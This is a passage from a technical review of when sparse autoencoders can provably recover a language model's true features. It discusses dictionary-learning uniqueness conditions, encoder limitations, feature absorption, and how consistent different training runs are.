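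An SAE also differs from PCA in that its loss covers the whole activation, including the part that is nonlinear in the sources. In the step-function example with 100 sources and 10,000 measurements, this nonlinear remainder makes up 36 per cent of the variance, and PCA discards about 99 per cent of it. An SAE with all 100 source directions in its dictionary would still leave that 36 per cent unexplained, and it could lower its loss by using more directions for the remainder. Those directions would represent nonlinear functions of the sources, not the sources themselves. Running PCA first could remove most of the remainder, but choosing how many components to keep requires a spectral gap, and the spectra of language models have no clear gap.

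The two theories overlap when a sparse dictionary has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) tested such a case with 64 wave patterns on an 8 by 8 grid of pixels. They mixed eight patterns at a time, added noise, and ran FastICA on the results. It recovered the 64 patterns, less precisely as the noise increased. Superposition falls outside this overlap because it involves more directions than dimensions.

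### The case for a combined guarantee

Even if the theorem itself doesn't transfer, its strategy might: prove that the mixture is close to linear, then use a method that can separate linear mixtures. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, propose a framework of this kind, with compressed sensing in place of ICA. A later version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), keeps the same three steps:

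1. Identifiability theory shows that a network trained to classify its inputs represents the hidden variables behind them up to a linear map.
2. Compressed sensing shows that a sparse code can recover those variables from fewer dimensions than there are variables.
3. Tests of interpretability measure whether the recovered variables make sense to people, since nobody knows the true ones.

Klindt and colleagues also tested linearity directly. They gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activation for the third. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the raw pixels gave no such advantage. This is encouraging, but ten examples with two objects each are a small test of a claim about thousands of features.

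The main objection is to the first step, which relies on Reizinger and colleagues' theorem about classifiers. That theorem assumes that the activation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables (M = N), but the second step is useful only if M is smaller than N. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

The mismatch matters because the proof requires a classifier that gets all the log-odds between classes right. In Reizinger and colleagues' model, the correct log-odds are linear functions of the N hidden variables. The classifier computes its log-odds from M activation dimensions, so they can depend on at most M independent combinations of those variables. If the classes depend on more than M combinations, no such classifier can get all the log-odds right, and the proof doesn't apply.

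The argument still holds in a special case. If the classes depend on only M combinations of the N variables, an ideal classifier's activations are a linear map of the variables to fewer dimensions, as in superposition. But Reizinger and colleagues' variables form a unit vector whose entries are usually all nonzero, while compressed sensing requires most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues also list this as an open problem. A complete proof would need a data model with both sparse variables and linear log-odds.

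If the first step did hold, the second would need relatively few dimensions. The number required for compressed sensing grows only as K log(N/K), where N is the total number of variables and K is the number active. Ignoring the constant factor, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for a million features if no more than about 545 were active at once. But compressed sensing assumes that the mixing matrix is known, while interpretability researchers have to learn it. Klindt and colleagues also point out that an SAE's encoder is too simple to achieve the recovery that the theory allows. They cite work by O'Neill and colleagues in which more expressive encoders recovered codes better.

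The third step assumes that a true feature is always more interpretable than a mixture of features. Sparse codes tend to score well on tests of interpretability. In a study of word embeddings by Faruqui and colleagues, people correctly identified the odd word out in a group 57 per cent of the time with the original coordinates and 71 per cent with sparse ones. But a component for every sport except tennis would also seem interpretable. People's judgements also depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. High scores therefore can't make up for a gap in the first two steps.

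### When an activation has only one sparse code

Sparse methods also have guarantees. The first ones assume the dictionary is known and concern whether an activation could have two different sparse codes. Three standard measures address this question, and the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane illustrates all three.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. In the example, any two directions are independent, but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. If the spark is greater than 2k, every activation has at most one code with k or fewer active directions. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would give zero, so the directions at those entries would be dependent. In the example, codes are therefore unique when only one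 active direction is allowed, but not when two are allowed, since (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) give the same activation.

According to Garfinkle and Hillar, almost every dictionary in N dimensions satisfies the spark condition as long as N is at least 2k. In 768 dimensions, up to 384 features could be active at once, however many there were in total. But the condition does not account for noise. Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, yet noise of less than 2 per cent of the activation's length could make one look like the other.

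Coherence, written μ, is the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring sign. It is ½ in the example. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that codes are unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

which gives k < 1.5 here, and so again allows one active direction. Coherence is easy to compute, but it is pessimistic for large dictionaries. With 30,000 directions in 768 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.036, by a bound due to Welch. Even the best possible arrangement would therefore guarantee uniqueness for only 14 active features. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.21, which guarantees it for two.

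The restricted isometry property takes account of whole groups of directions. A dictionary has this property with constant δ if every code z with at most k nonzero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

so that sparse codes keep roughly their length. In the example, the squared length of a code with two active directions changes by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so δ is 0.5. With three active directions the factor can be zero, and δ is 1. If δ is small enough for codes with 2k active directions, a computer can find the right k-sparse code efficiently by minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients, and a little noise changes the answer only a little. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once the number of dimensions is large enough for compressed sensing.

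Coherence is the only one of these measures that researchers can compute for a large dictionary. Deciding whether a matrix meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every case, and computing the restricted isometry constant is also intractable in general. Nelson and colleagues write that it is "poorly understood" whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions. They add that a standard SAE encoder isn't expressive enough to compute the usual solutions to the sparse coding problem, which are the only ones with a practical identifiability theory.

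*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports a way to avoid calculating the spark. If a TopK SAE has exactly sparse codes and zero reconstruction error, its encoder and decoder satisfy a round-trip condition, which implies that the spark is greater than 2k. But Engels and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of language model SAEs is far from zero, even with a million directions.

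### When the data determine the dictionary

A proof that the dictionary is unique has to rule out every other dictionary that could reconstruct the same data from equally sparse codes. Proving that the codes are unique for a given dictionary is not enough.

When only one feature is active at a time, each activation is a multiple of a single true direction. If another dictionary also uses one direction per activation, each true direction must be a multiple of one of that dictionary's directions. Two different true directions can't match the same one, because they would then be parallel. So if the two dictionaries are the same size, they must be identical up to order, sign and scale.

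If each activation combines two features, the activations that use a given pair lie in a plane. With enough activations from that plane, any other dictionary that also reconstructs each activation from two directions must use the same pair of directions for at least two activations that aren't parallel, so that pair spans the same plane. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 only along the direction of feature 1, so the planes determine the individual directions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, extend this argument to any number of active features.

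Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an earlier uniqueness theorem in 2006. It required the true dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and every combination of k features to appear in at least k + 1 activations, with no accidental dependencies. It also required any alternative dictionary to satisfy the spark condition, which is a problem because nobody can know in advance what an alternative looks like. Hillar and Sommer removed this last requirement. Under Hillar and Sommer's conditions, any algorithm that reconstructs the data exactly, with k-sparse codes and a dictionary of the right size, has found the true features.

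They also describe an experiment that resembles superposition. Researchers compressed small image patches to half their dimensions with a random matrix, then learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed data. The dictionary's directions looked random, but correlating the codes with the original patches revealed the striped Gabor patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Sparse methods can therefore recover meaningful features after compression, at least for images.

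Aharon and colleagues' theorem requires samples of every combination of k features, which is a serious limitation. An SAE with 16,000 directions and 60 active at a time, about the size of one that Engels and colleagues studied, has about 10¹⁷⁰ combinations, more than any dataset could contain.

Garfinkle and Hillar prove that far fewer combinations are enough. Suppose nine features form a 3 by 3 grid, and the only features ever active together are the three in a row or the three in a column. This gives six combinations instead of the 84 possible ones. Each feature is still identifiable because it is the only one that its row and column share. However, the theorem requires more than 168 activations from each combination, and this number also grows very rapidly with k. With 16,000 features and 60 active, the total would exceed 10¹⁷⁶. Smaller samples may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee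 it.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise and for a dictionary that is too large. If the reconstruction error is small for every activation, the error in the directions is at most proportional to it. If each feature appears in r combinations and the learned dictionary has e directions too many, at least

m − (r − 1)e

of the m true directions are still among the learned ones. In the grid, r is 2, so a dictionary with 12 directions instead of nine must contain at least six of the true ones. But this guarantee weakens quickly when features appear in many combinations. If each of 16,000 features appeared in 1,000 combinations, 17 extra directions would be enough to remove it entirely.

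Assuming that the codes are random can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Spielman, Wang and Wright proved in 2012 that if the codes are random and sparse and the dictionary is square, on the order of N log N samples are enough to determine both the codes and the dictionary. For N = 768, this is about 5,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. They also gave an algorithm that finds the dictionary in a reasonable time if the codes are sparse enough. The algorithm relies on the fact that each feature's list of values across the samples is sparser than any mixture of such lists. But a square dictionary has no more features than dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover superposition.

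Peng and colleagues prove a different kind of uniqueness theorem, for efficient dictionaries, which describe a set of inputs with few directions and short codes. If a dictionary is efficient enough, any other comparably efficient dictionary must largely agree with it. They call the directions of such a dictionary atoms, and give conditions under which an SAE that is too small and trained on an unrepresentative sample of inputs still recovers some of them. This is closer to practice than requiring the dictionary to have the right size, since nobody knows what that size is.

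### A guarantee with an unknown number of features

The classical theorems concern ideal dictionaries, but SAEs are trained by gradient descent. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove one theorem about which features the data determine and another about whether a training algorithm finds them.

In this model, each activation is a combination of at most s features with non-negative coefficients, where s stays fixed as the number of features n grows. Each feature must have a substantial average strength when active, and the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular. The most restrictive condition is that, among activations containing any feature i, the proportion that also contain any other feature j must be much smaller than 1/√n.

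Under these conditions, the data determine the feature directions up to a small error, even if n is unknown. Intuitively, averaging all activations that contain feature i keeps that feature at full strength and dilutes every other feature, which appears in only a few of them. Chen and colleagues' proof uses a more general version of this idea: for each feature, some linear combination of the data approximately isolates it.

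The theorem allows for feature splitting. Another dictionary that meets the same conditions may replace one feature with several directions, but a non-negative combination of those directions must reproduce the original one. The smallest such dictionary is unique. An SAE whose directions overlap strongly doesn't meet the conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The co-occurrence condition is hard to satisfy in language. For 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1 per cent, but a tennis feature that always occurs with a sport feature has a co-occurrence of 100 per cent. Even independent features can violate the condition, because a feature active on 5 per cent of all tokens is also active on 5 per cent of the tokens where any given other feature is active. With a million features, each one would have to be active on far fewer than one token in a thousand.

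The limit also seems to matter in practice. In an experiment with 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that the proportion of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, about 6 per cent here.

The training theorem covers a simplified SAE. Each direction has a fixed negative bias, which determines how often it is active, and the output is so small that the directions don't influence one another during training. If the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, all features are about equally common, and the SAE is wide enough, gradient descent finds every feature within a constant number of steps. Each SAE direction must be active somewhat more often than the feature it learns, but less often than roughly the square root of that feature's frequency. For a feature active on one token in 10,000, the direction must be active on between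 0.01 and 1 per cent of tokens.

The required width is very large, because every feature needs at least one direction that happens to start close to it. If each activation contains s equally strong features and each SAE direction is active on a proportion p of the data, the theorem requires roughly

n(1/p)^s

directions. For 384 features, s = 3 and p = 0.01, this is 384 million. In experiments of this kind, Chen and colleagues needed only about a thousand. They explain that in a normal SAE the directions do interact: once one of them has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so the others learn something else. The theorem leaves out this effect, which makes it too pessimistic about width.

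It is also unrealistic about how often features occur, since some words and topics in language are far more common than others. When half of the artificial features were less than 30% as common as the others, the simple algorithm recovered far fewer features. A second version, which divides the SAE's directions into groups with different activity rates, still found a good portion of the rare features when they were less than a tenth as common. Chen and colleagues applied this second version to language models, but the proof covers only the simple algorithm.

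### When the best sparse autoencoder is wrong

Chen and colleagues show that an SAE can recover the features under favourable conditions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that an SAE generally fails to recover them even when it reaches the lowest possible loss.

One proof assumes that the features are independent and non-negative, that each is zero with probability S, and that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no bias and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Under these assumptions, if the feature directions form certain regular shapes, an SAE with exactly these directions minimises the loss. Even so, this SAE can return the wrong feature values.

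One example from Cui and colleagues has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. They call this feature shrinking, but the failure comes from the mixing rather than the SAE. The second and third features point in opposite directions, so the activation contains only the difference between their values, 0.2. Without further assumptions, no decoder could recover 1.0 and 0.8.

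Another example does show a weakness of the SAE. Three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Again the activation doesn't determine the original values, but a good sparse coding method would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reproduces the activation exactly. The SAE's values don't reproduce it, because the encoder measures the activation along each direction separately and can't correct for the overlap between directions.

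Both problems disappear if only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that as S approaches 1, an SAE with the true directions minimises the loss and returns the right values. They also state that this solution is unique if the SAE has as many directions as there are features. Both results require the angle between any two feature directions to be at least 90 degrees. At most 2N directions in N dimensions can satisfy this, so the results cover at most 1,536 features in a layer of 768 dimensions.

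The paper's test used 200 features in 20 dimensions, more than this condition allows. As the features became sparser, fewer of them activated each SAE direction on average. This supports the claim that sparsity helps, but it doesn't test the theorem. The paper's proposed remedy is to give more weight in the loss to dimensions that seem to encode fewer features. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average, though that score doesn't measure whether the SAE recovered the hidden features.

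### Zero loss with the wrong features

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the encoder and decoder share weights. It also covers related methods, such as transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input.

They replace the true loss with a simpler one that considers each feature on its own. If every feature is active with probability 1 − S, and C is the largest possible squared error, they bound the difference between the two losses by

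n²(1 − S)²C

Since n(1 − S) is the average number of active features, the bound is C times the square of that average. With an average of 0.1 active features, the bound is 1 per cent of C. With an average of one, it equals C and is uninformative. SAEs for language models typically use dozens of active features. The bound also depends on features rarely occurring together more often than chance, because the simpler loss ignores any feature that is never active alone.

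Within this approximation, the true features give a loss close to zero if their directions overlap little, but other solutions can reach zero too. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples with four features, the SAE reached almost zero loss although none of its directions matched a true one.

An SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly even if its directions don't match the features. Suppose four features in a plane point right, left, up and down. An SAE with a ReLU and these four directions does this, and it still does if we rotate all four directions by 45 degrees, because each pair of opposite directions captures the positive and negative values along one axis. The example meets all the conditions of the uniqueness theorem that Cui and colleagues state for the ReLU, so it contradicts the theorem. The same construction works in any number of dimensions, with two directions per dimension.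 With no limit on sparsity, 1,536 directions are therefore enough to reconstruct every 768-dimensional activation of GPT-2 Small perfectly, whatever its features are.

Sparsity rules out this wrong answer. When only one feature is active, the true directions need one nonzero coefficient and the rotated ones need two. An SAE limited to one active direction, or penalised for the sum of its coefficients, would therefore have a lower loss with the true ones. The classical theorems include a sparsity limit, but theories based only on reconstruction omit it.

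Training may also stop before it reaches the lowest loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two SAE directions, only one of which can be active at a time. One direction is active for both features and reconstructs each as their average, while the other is never active. The loss doesn't fall if only the encoder changes slightly or if only the decoder changes, so training can get stuck there even though a perfect solution exists. This may explain why researchers find it useful to restart dead directions. Tang and colleagues prove that feature absorption can create similar traps when features form hierarchies.

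One paper proposes fixing some of a sparse autoencoder's directions at known feature directions, which improved recovery in its experiments. This requires researchers to know some of the features in advance.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes the results of Cui et al. and Tang et al. as counterparts of older dictionary theorems, because they too depend on specific assumptions about the data. It instead studies what the best dictionary must look like for any data. This avoids assumptions that activations may violate, but its theorems don't assume a set of true features, so they can't guarantee recovering them.

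### Which assumptions researchers can check

Most of these assumptions concern the true features, which nobody can observe. Checking them on an SAE's own features is partly circular. For example, a TopK SAE always has k active directions, however many features are active in the model. Labelled properties of text give more independent evidence, which can show that an assumption is false but not that it is true.

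| Assumption | Where it matters | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are sparse linear mixtures | All the theorems | Reconstruction error, although a low error is also possible with wrong features |
| The dictionary has unique sparse codes | Classical theorems | Coherence of the learned dictionary; spark and restricted isometry are intractable at this size |
| The data contain enough combinations | Classical theorems | The sample size, which is always far too small for the general theorems |
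| Features rarely occur together | Chen and colleagues | Co-occurrence of labelled properties; a single parent and child are enough to violate it |
| Features are about equally common | Chen and colleagues | Frequencies of words and topics, which differ enormously |
| Features are independent | Cui and colleagues | Correlations between labelled properties |
| No two directions have a positive overlap | Cui and colleagues | Impossible with more than twice as many features as dimensions |
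| On average, far fewer than one feature is active | Tang and colleagues | Any text with several recognisable properties at once is evidence against it |

Shi and colleagues conclude that applying a theorem that guarantees recovery to a model requires evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold, or a proof that small violations do little harm. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that small amounts of noise do little harm, but none of the theorems about SAEs allows for the strong co-occurrence of features found in language.

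Peng and colleagues suggest testing a theorem's consequences instead. If SAEs recover atoms, the features of a small SAE should persist in larger ones, and SAEs trained on different data should learn overlapping sets of features. Researchers can test both predictions without knowing the true features. A failed prediction would count against the theory more strongly than a successful one would support it, because different SAEs could learn the same wrong features.

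## Whether trained sparse autoencoders find the features

Even if the data determine the right dictionary, training may not find it. The encoder may be too simple to compute the right codes, or a different dictionary may have a lower loss.

### What a one-step encoder can't compute

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard SAE's one-step encoder can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that a slower method would succeed. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

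To see why, suppose that the features are non-negative and a ReLU encoder estimates feature i as ReLU(w_i · x + b_i). Whenever feature i is active, the estimate must equal the feature's value, whichever other feature is active with it. So if d_i is the direction of feature i, w_i · d_i must be , and w_i must be perpendicular to every other feature's direction. With more features than dimensions, the other directions usually span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and w_i · d_i cannot be 1. In the example of three directions 120 degrees apart, w₁ would have to be perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃, which is impossible in a plane. If only one feature is active at a time, the problem disappears, at least in this example, because w_i · d_j can then also be negative, and the ReLU turns negative results into zero.

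The theorem covers all possible sparse codes, so it doesn't give the size of the error for the codes that actually occur. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that even an encoder that is expressive enough has to be trained well enough to return the best code.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap with 16 artificial features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and its estimates. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than a standard one, and a separate search for each activation scored highest. They also trained dictionaries of 16,896 directions on a layer of GPT-2 Small. On an automated interpretability test, features from the encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, compared with about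 0.6 for both a standard SAE and a search-based method. They say they hadn't optimised the search-based method for data of this size.

### Encoder or dictionary

A poor code can also come from a poor dictionary. To separate the two causes, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that refines a code over a hundred or more steps. Their data had 10 artificial features active at a time.

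With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true features, even with 10,000 features. With an SAE's dictionary, FISTA mostly did no better than the SAE's own encoder, and both had correlations between about 0.15 and 0.4. A classical method that alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

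Their results include one exception, where the SAE's encoder was weaker than the directions it had learned. With 100 features, the TopK SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using the SAE's directions. But only about half of the directions that the SAE's own encoder activated were correct.

The failures with many features may also be due to a lack of data. These tests used 5,000 training activations, so with 10,000 features, each feature was active only about five times. The classical method also failed in that case, with a score of about 0.3. But more data didn't help the SAEs in the small problem with 100 features. The classical method reached 0.98 there after 1,000 activations, while the ReLU and TopK SAEs were still between 0.35 and 0.45 after 100,000.

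Results on language models agree with this but are less informative, because nobody knows the true features. Engels and colleagues found that a better search with the same dictionary reduced an SAE's error only slightly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on raw activations from Gemma 2 2B and on codes computed from them. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8 per cent with the classical method, 95.6 with the raw activations and 94.6 with a TopK SAE.

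### Assumptions built into the encoder

In 2025, Hindupur and colleagues argued that every SAE design assumes something about how features are arranged, and can miss features that are arranged differently. A ReLU unit, for example, is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a layer encoded temperature along a straight line, a unit could respond to everything above 25 degrees, but no unit could respond only to mild weather. TopK also assumes that every activation needs the same number of directions.

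Standard encoders also assume that directions barely overlap. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.5 and their features have values 1 and 0.8. An encoder that measures the activation along each direction separately returns 1.4 and 1.3, because each measurement includes half of the other feature. Matching pursuit, which picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, returns 1.4 and 0.6. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain that FISTA avoids this error because it adjusts all the values together. It would return 1 and 0.8, shrunk slightly by its sparsity penalty.

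### When two runs must agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues studied when two training runs are certain to return nearly the same directions and codes. Their first theorem shows that two runs can agree on the directions and still produce different codes. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), and unit vectors along (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions and also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two. One encoder could use the first pair for every activation in the plane and another could use the second pair, with the same error and sparsity.

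The theorem extends this example to any limit k ≥ 2 on the number of active directions. It proves that such dictionaries exist but doesn't show that SAEs learn them. The dictionary in the proof is quite artificial, since all its directions lie in a k-dimensional subspace.

The restricted isometry property would rule out this ambiguity, but it covers far too many combinations of directions to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, and call this the approximate restricted isometry property. For any two activations in the data, every code that uses only directions active in at least one of them must keep roughly the same length when the dictionary turns it into an activation.

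Researchers can estimate how well a dictionary satisfies this condition by averaging (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of D_SᵀD_S, where D_S contains the pooled directions. The average is zero if the directions are perpendicular, and about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. However, the theorem requires a limit on the worst case, which can be large even when the average is small.

The main theorem says that two SAEs must nearly agree if both satisfy the approximate restricted isometry property with constant δ and reconstruct every activation with an error of length at most ε, where ε is small enough. Each direction must also be the only one that some two observed combinations share, and the codes within each combination must vary in all k dimensions. Then, after reordering and sign changes, corresponding directions differ by at most

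2(1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ))

where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) and ζ measures how varied the codes are. A similar bound applies to the codes, and both bounds go to zero with ε.

The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's argument about planes that meet in a line. If both SAEs reconstruct the same activations well, the subspaces spanned by their active directions must nearly coincide. Where two such subspaces share one direction, their intersection determines that direction in both SAEs.

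Nelson and colleagues later checked the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They found that one of the original assumptions was too weak and replaced it. The Lean proof covers the main argument, but not the step that derives the diversity condition from the new assumption.

With k = 40 and activations of length 1, the theorem requires ε to be at most about 0.7 per cent of the activation's length, even if δ is zero and ζ is as large as possible. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, the smallest mean squared error was 0.148, which corresponds to an error of about 38 per cent of the length. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these SAEs, though runs may agree well even when its conditions fail.

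Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the directions are right. If the true features satisfied the same conditions, with the same number of directions and the same k, they would count as one of the two solutions, and the SAE would have to match them. But a hierarchy of features breaks these conditions, because if tennis never occurs without sport, any two combinations that share tennis also share sport.

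### Better reconstruction without better agreement

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE in three steps. They first allowed negative coefficients. Next they added a penalty on the eigenvalue estimate. Finally they replaced the encoder with one that refines its code five times:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(S z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, and the learned matrix S lets each estimate correct the next.

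They tested each version on artificial data and on Pythia-160M. Both tests used 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. In the table, "directions" is the average cosine between matched directions from two runs. "Codes" is the number of directions active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Artificial: error | Directions | Codes | Pythia: error | Directions | Codes |
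|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, agreement between directions rose from 0.606 to 0.999, mostly from allowing negative coefficients. The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage, because the data contained negative coefficients and TopK normally produces only positive ones. The multistep encoder had the largest effect on the codes. With the dictionaries from the second row, a slower search had already raised agreement between codes from 0.487 to 0.914, which showed that the encoder was the bottleneck.

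On Pythia, the multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but also the least agreement, slightly less than the standard TopK SAE. The same happened with activations from an image model. Nelson and colleagues think that training fails to find the best solution. It's also possible that several dictionaries of this size are equally good, and that a more flexible encoder can reach more of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that lower reconstruction error isn't evidence that an SAE has found more stable features.

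### How much training runs disagree

Other researchers' measurements of agreement between standard SAEs at first seem contradictory. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a direction as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same direction in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their directions.

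Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They matched only the decoder directions, and the average cosine between matched directions was 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each direction in one run reappeared in the others, counting a match when the decoder cosine was at least 0.7.

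| Study | Activations | Directions | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Share of directions matched in encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average cosine of matched decoder directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Share found in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |

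An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the features are the same, but the difference in measures only partly explains why the two studies' results differ. In Song and colleagues' experiment, 83 per cent of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so their SAEs probably agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's. Song and colleagues' SAEs were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs share more directions. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

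The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. In their study, 81 per cent of the directions of such a ReLU SAE were stable, although it reconstructed the activations less well. Song and colleagues found the most agreement with TopK and the similar BatchTopK. Many directions in their standard ReLU SAEs were rarely active, which lowered the average agreement.

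Rare directions were generally less stable in their TopK SAEs too. The average cosine was 0.51 for directions active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens in a million and 0.96 for the most common. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of directions that almost never reappeared fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Two runs can agree poorly even when both have found the features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 directions on data with 80 artificial features. The true features had an average cosine of 0.95 with their best matches, but two SAEs agreed with each other only to 0.77. A dictionary with more directions than there are features can contain all the features while its extra directions vary from run to run.

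Another cause is that several features may share a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 directions spread out and another 20 in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but directions from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different pairs of directions can describe the same plane, as in Nelson and colleagues' first theorem. In GPT-2, too, the unstable directions from different runs occupied similar subspaces. Features encoded as circles or curves would be expected to produce the same result. Gerasimov and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that every unstable direction comes from a shared subspace.

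### Agreeing on the wrong features

Training runs can also agree because they all share the same error. Feature absorption is the clearest example. Suppose a model encodes sport and tennis along perpendicular directions of length 1, s and t, so text about tennis gives the activation s + t. An SAE with the true directions needs both to represent tennis. An SAE could instead use s for every other sport and the single direction (s + t)/√2 for tennis.

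Both dictionaries reconstruct these activations exactly, but the second needs only one active direction for each activation. On tennis, its coefficients sum to 1.41 instead of 2, so the wrong dictionary gets a lower sparsity penalty. A standard encoder can compute these codes. For instance, measuring the activation along s − t gives 1 for other sports and 0 for tennis, so the resulting "sport" feature does not activate on text about tennis. Paulo and Belrose mention a real example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a feature for words that start with L can fail to activate on "lion" because that word has its own feature.

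Comparing runs can't detect this error if every run makes it. Even comparing the SAE with the true features might miss it, because the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the true tennis direction, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. Absorption therefore doesn't explain why runs disagree. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their MLP SAEs, but they note that the available test may not suit this kind of SAE.

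Setting the wrong k, the limit on active directions, causes other errors. If k is too low, an SAE mixes correlated features together, as *Sparse but Wrong* showed. If k is too high, several different codes can reconstruct the same activation. Minimizing reconstruction error doesn't give the right k, because the error keeps falling as k rises. Song and colleagues found that, in artificial data, recovery of the true features and agreement between runs were both worse when k was too small or too large, so they suggest choosing the k with the highest agreement.

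Using agreement to choose k is harder on a real model. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80 in GPT-2, the SAE's explained variance rose from 86 to 90 per cent. The share of stable directions fell from 62 to 50 per cent, and the share that almost never reappeared rose from 5 to 12 per cent. Agreement was highest at the smallest k they tried, so there was no peak to show which k was right. A low k might also produce more absorption, which agreement can't detect.

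### Tests on untrained networks

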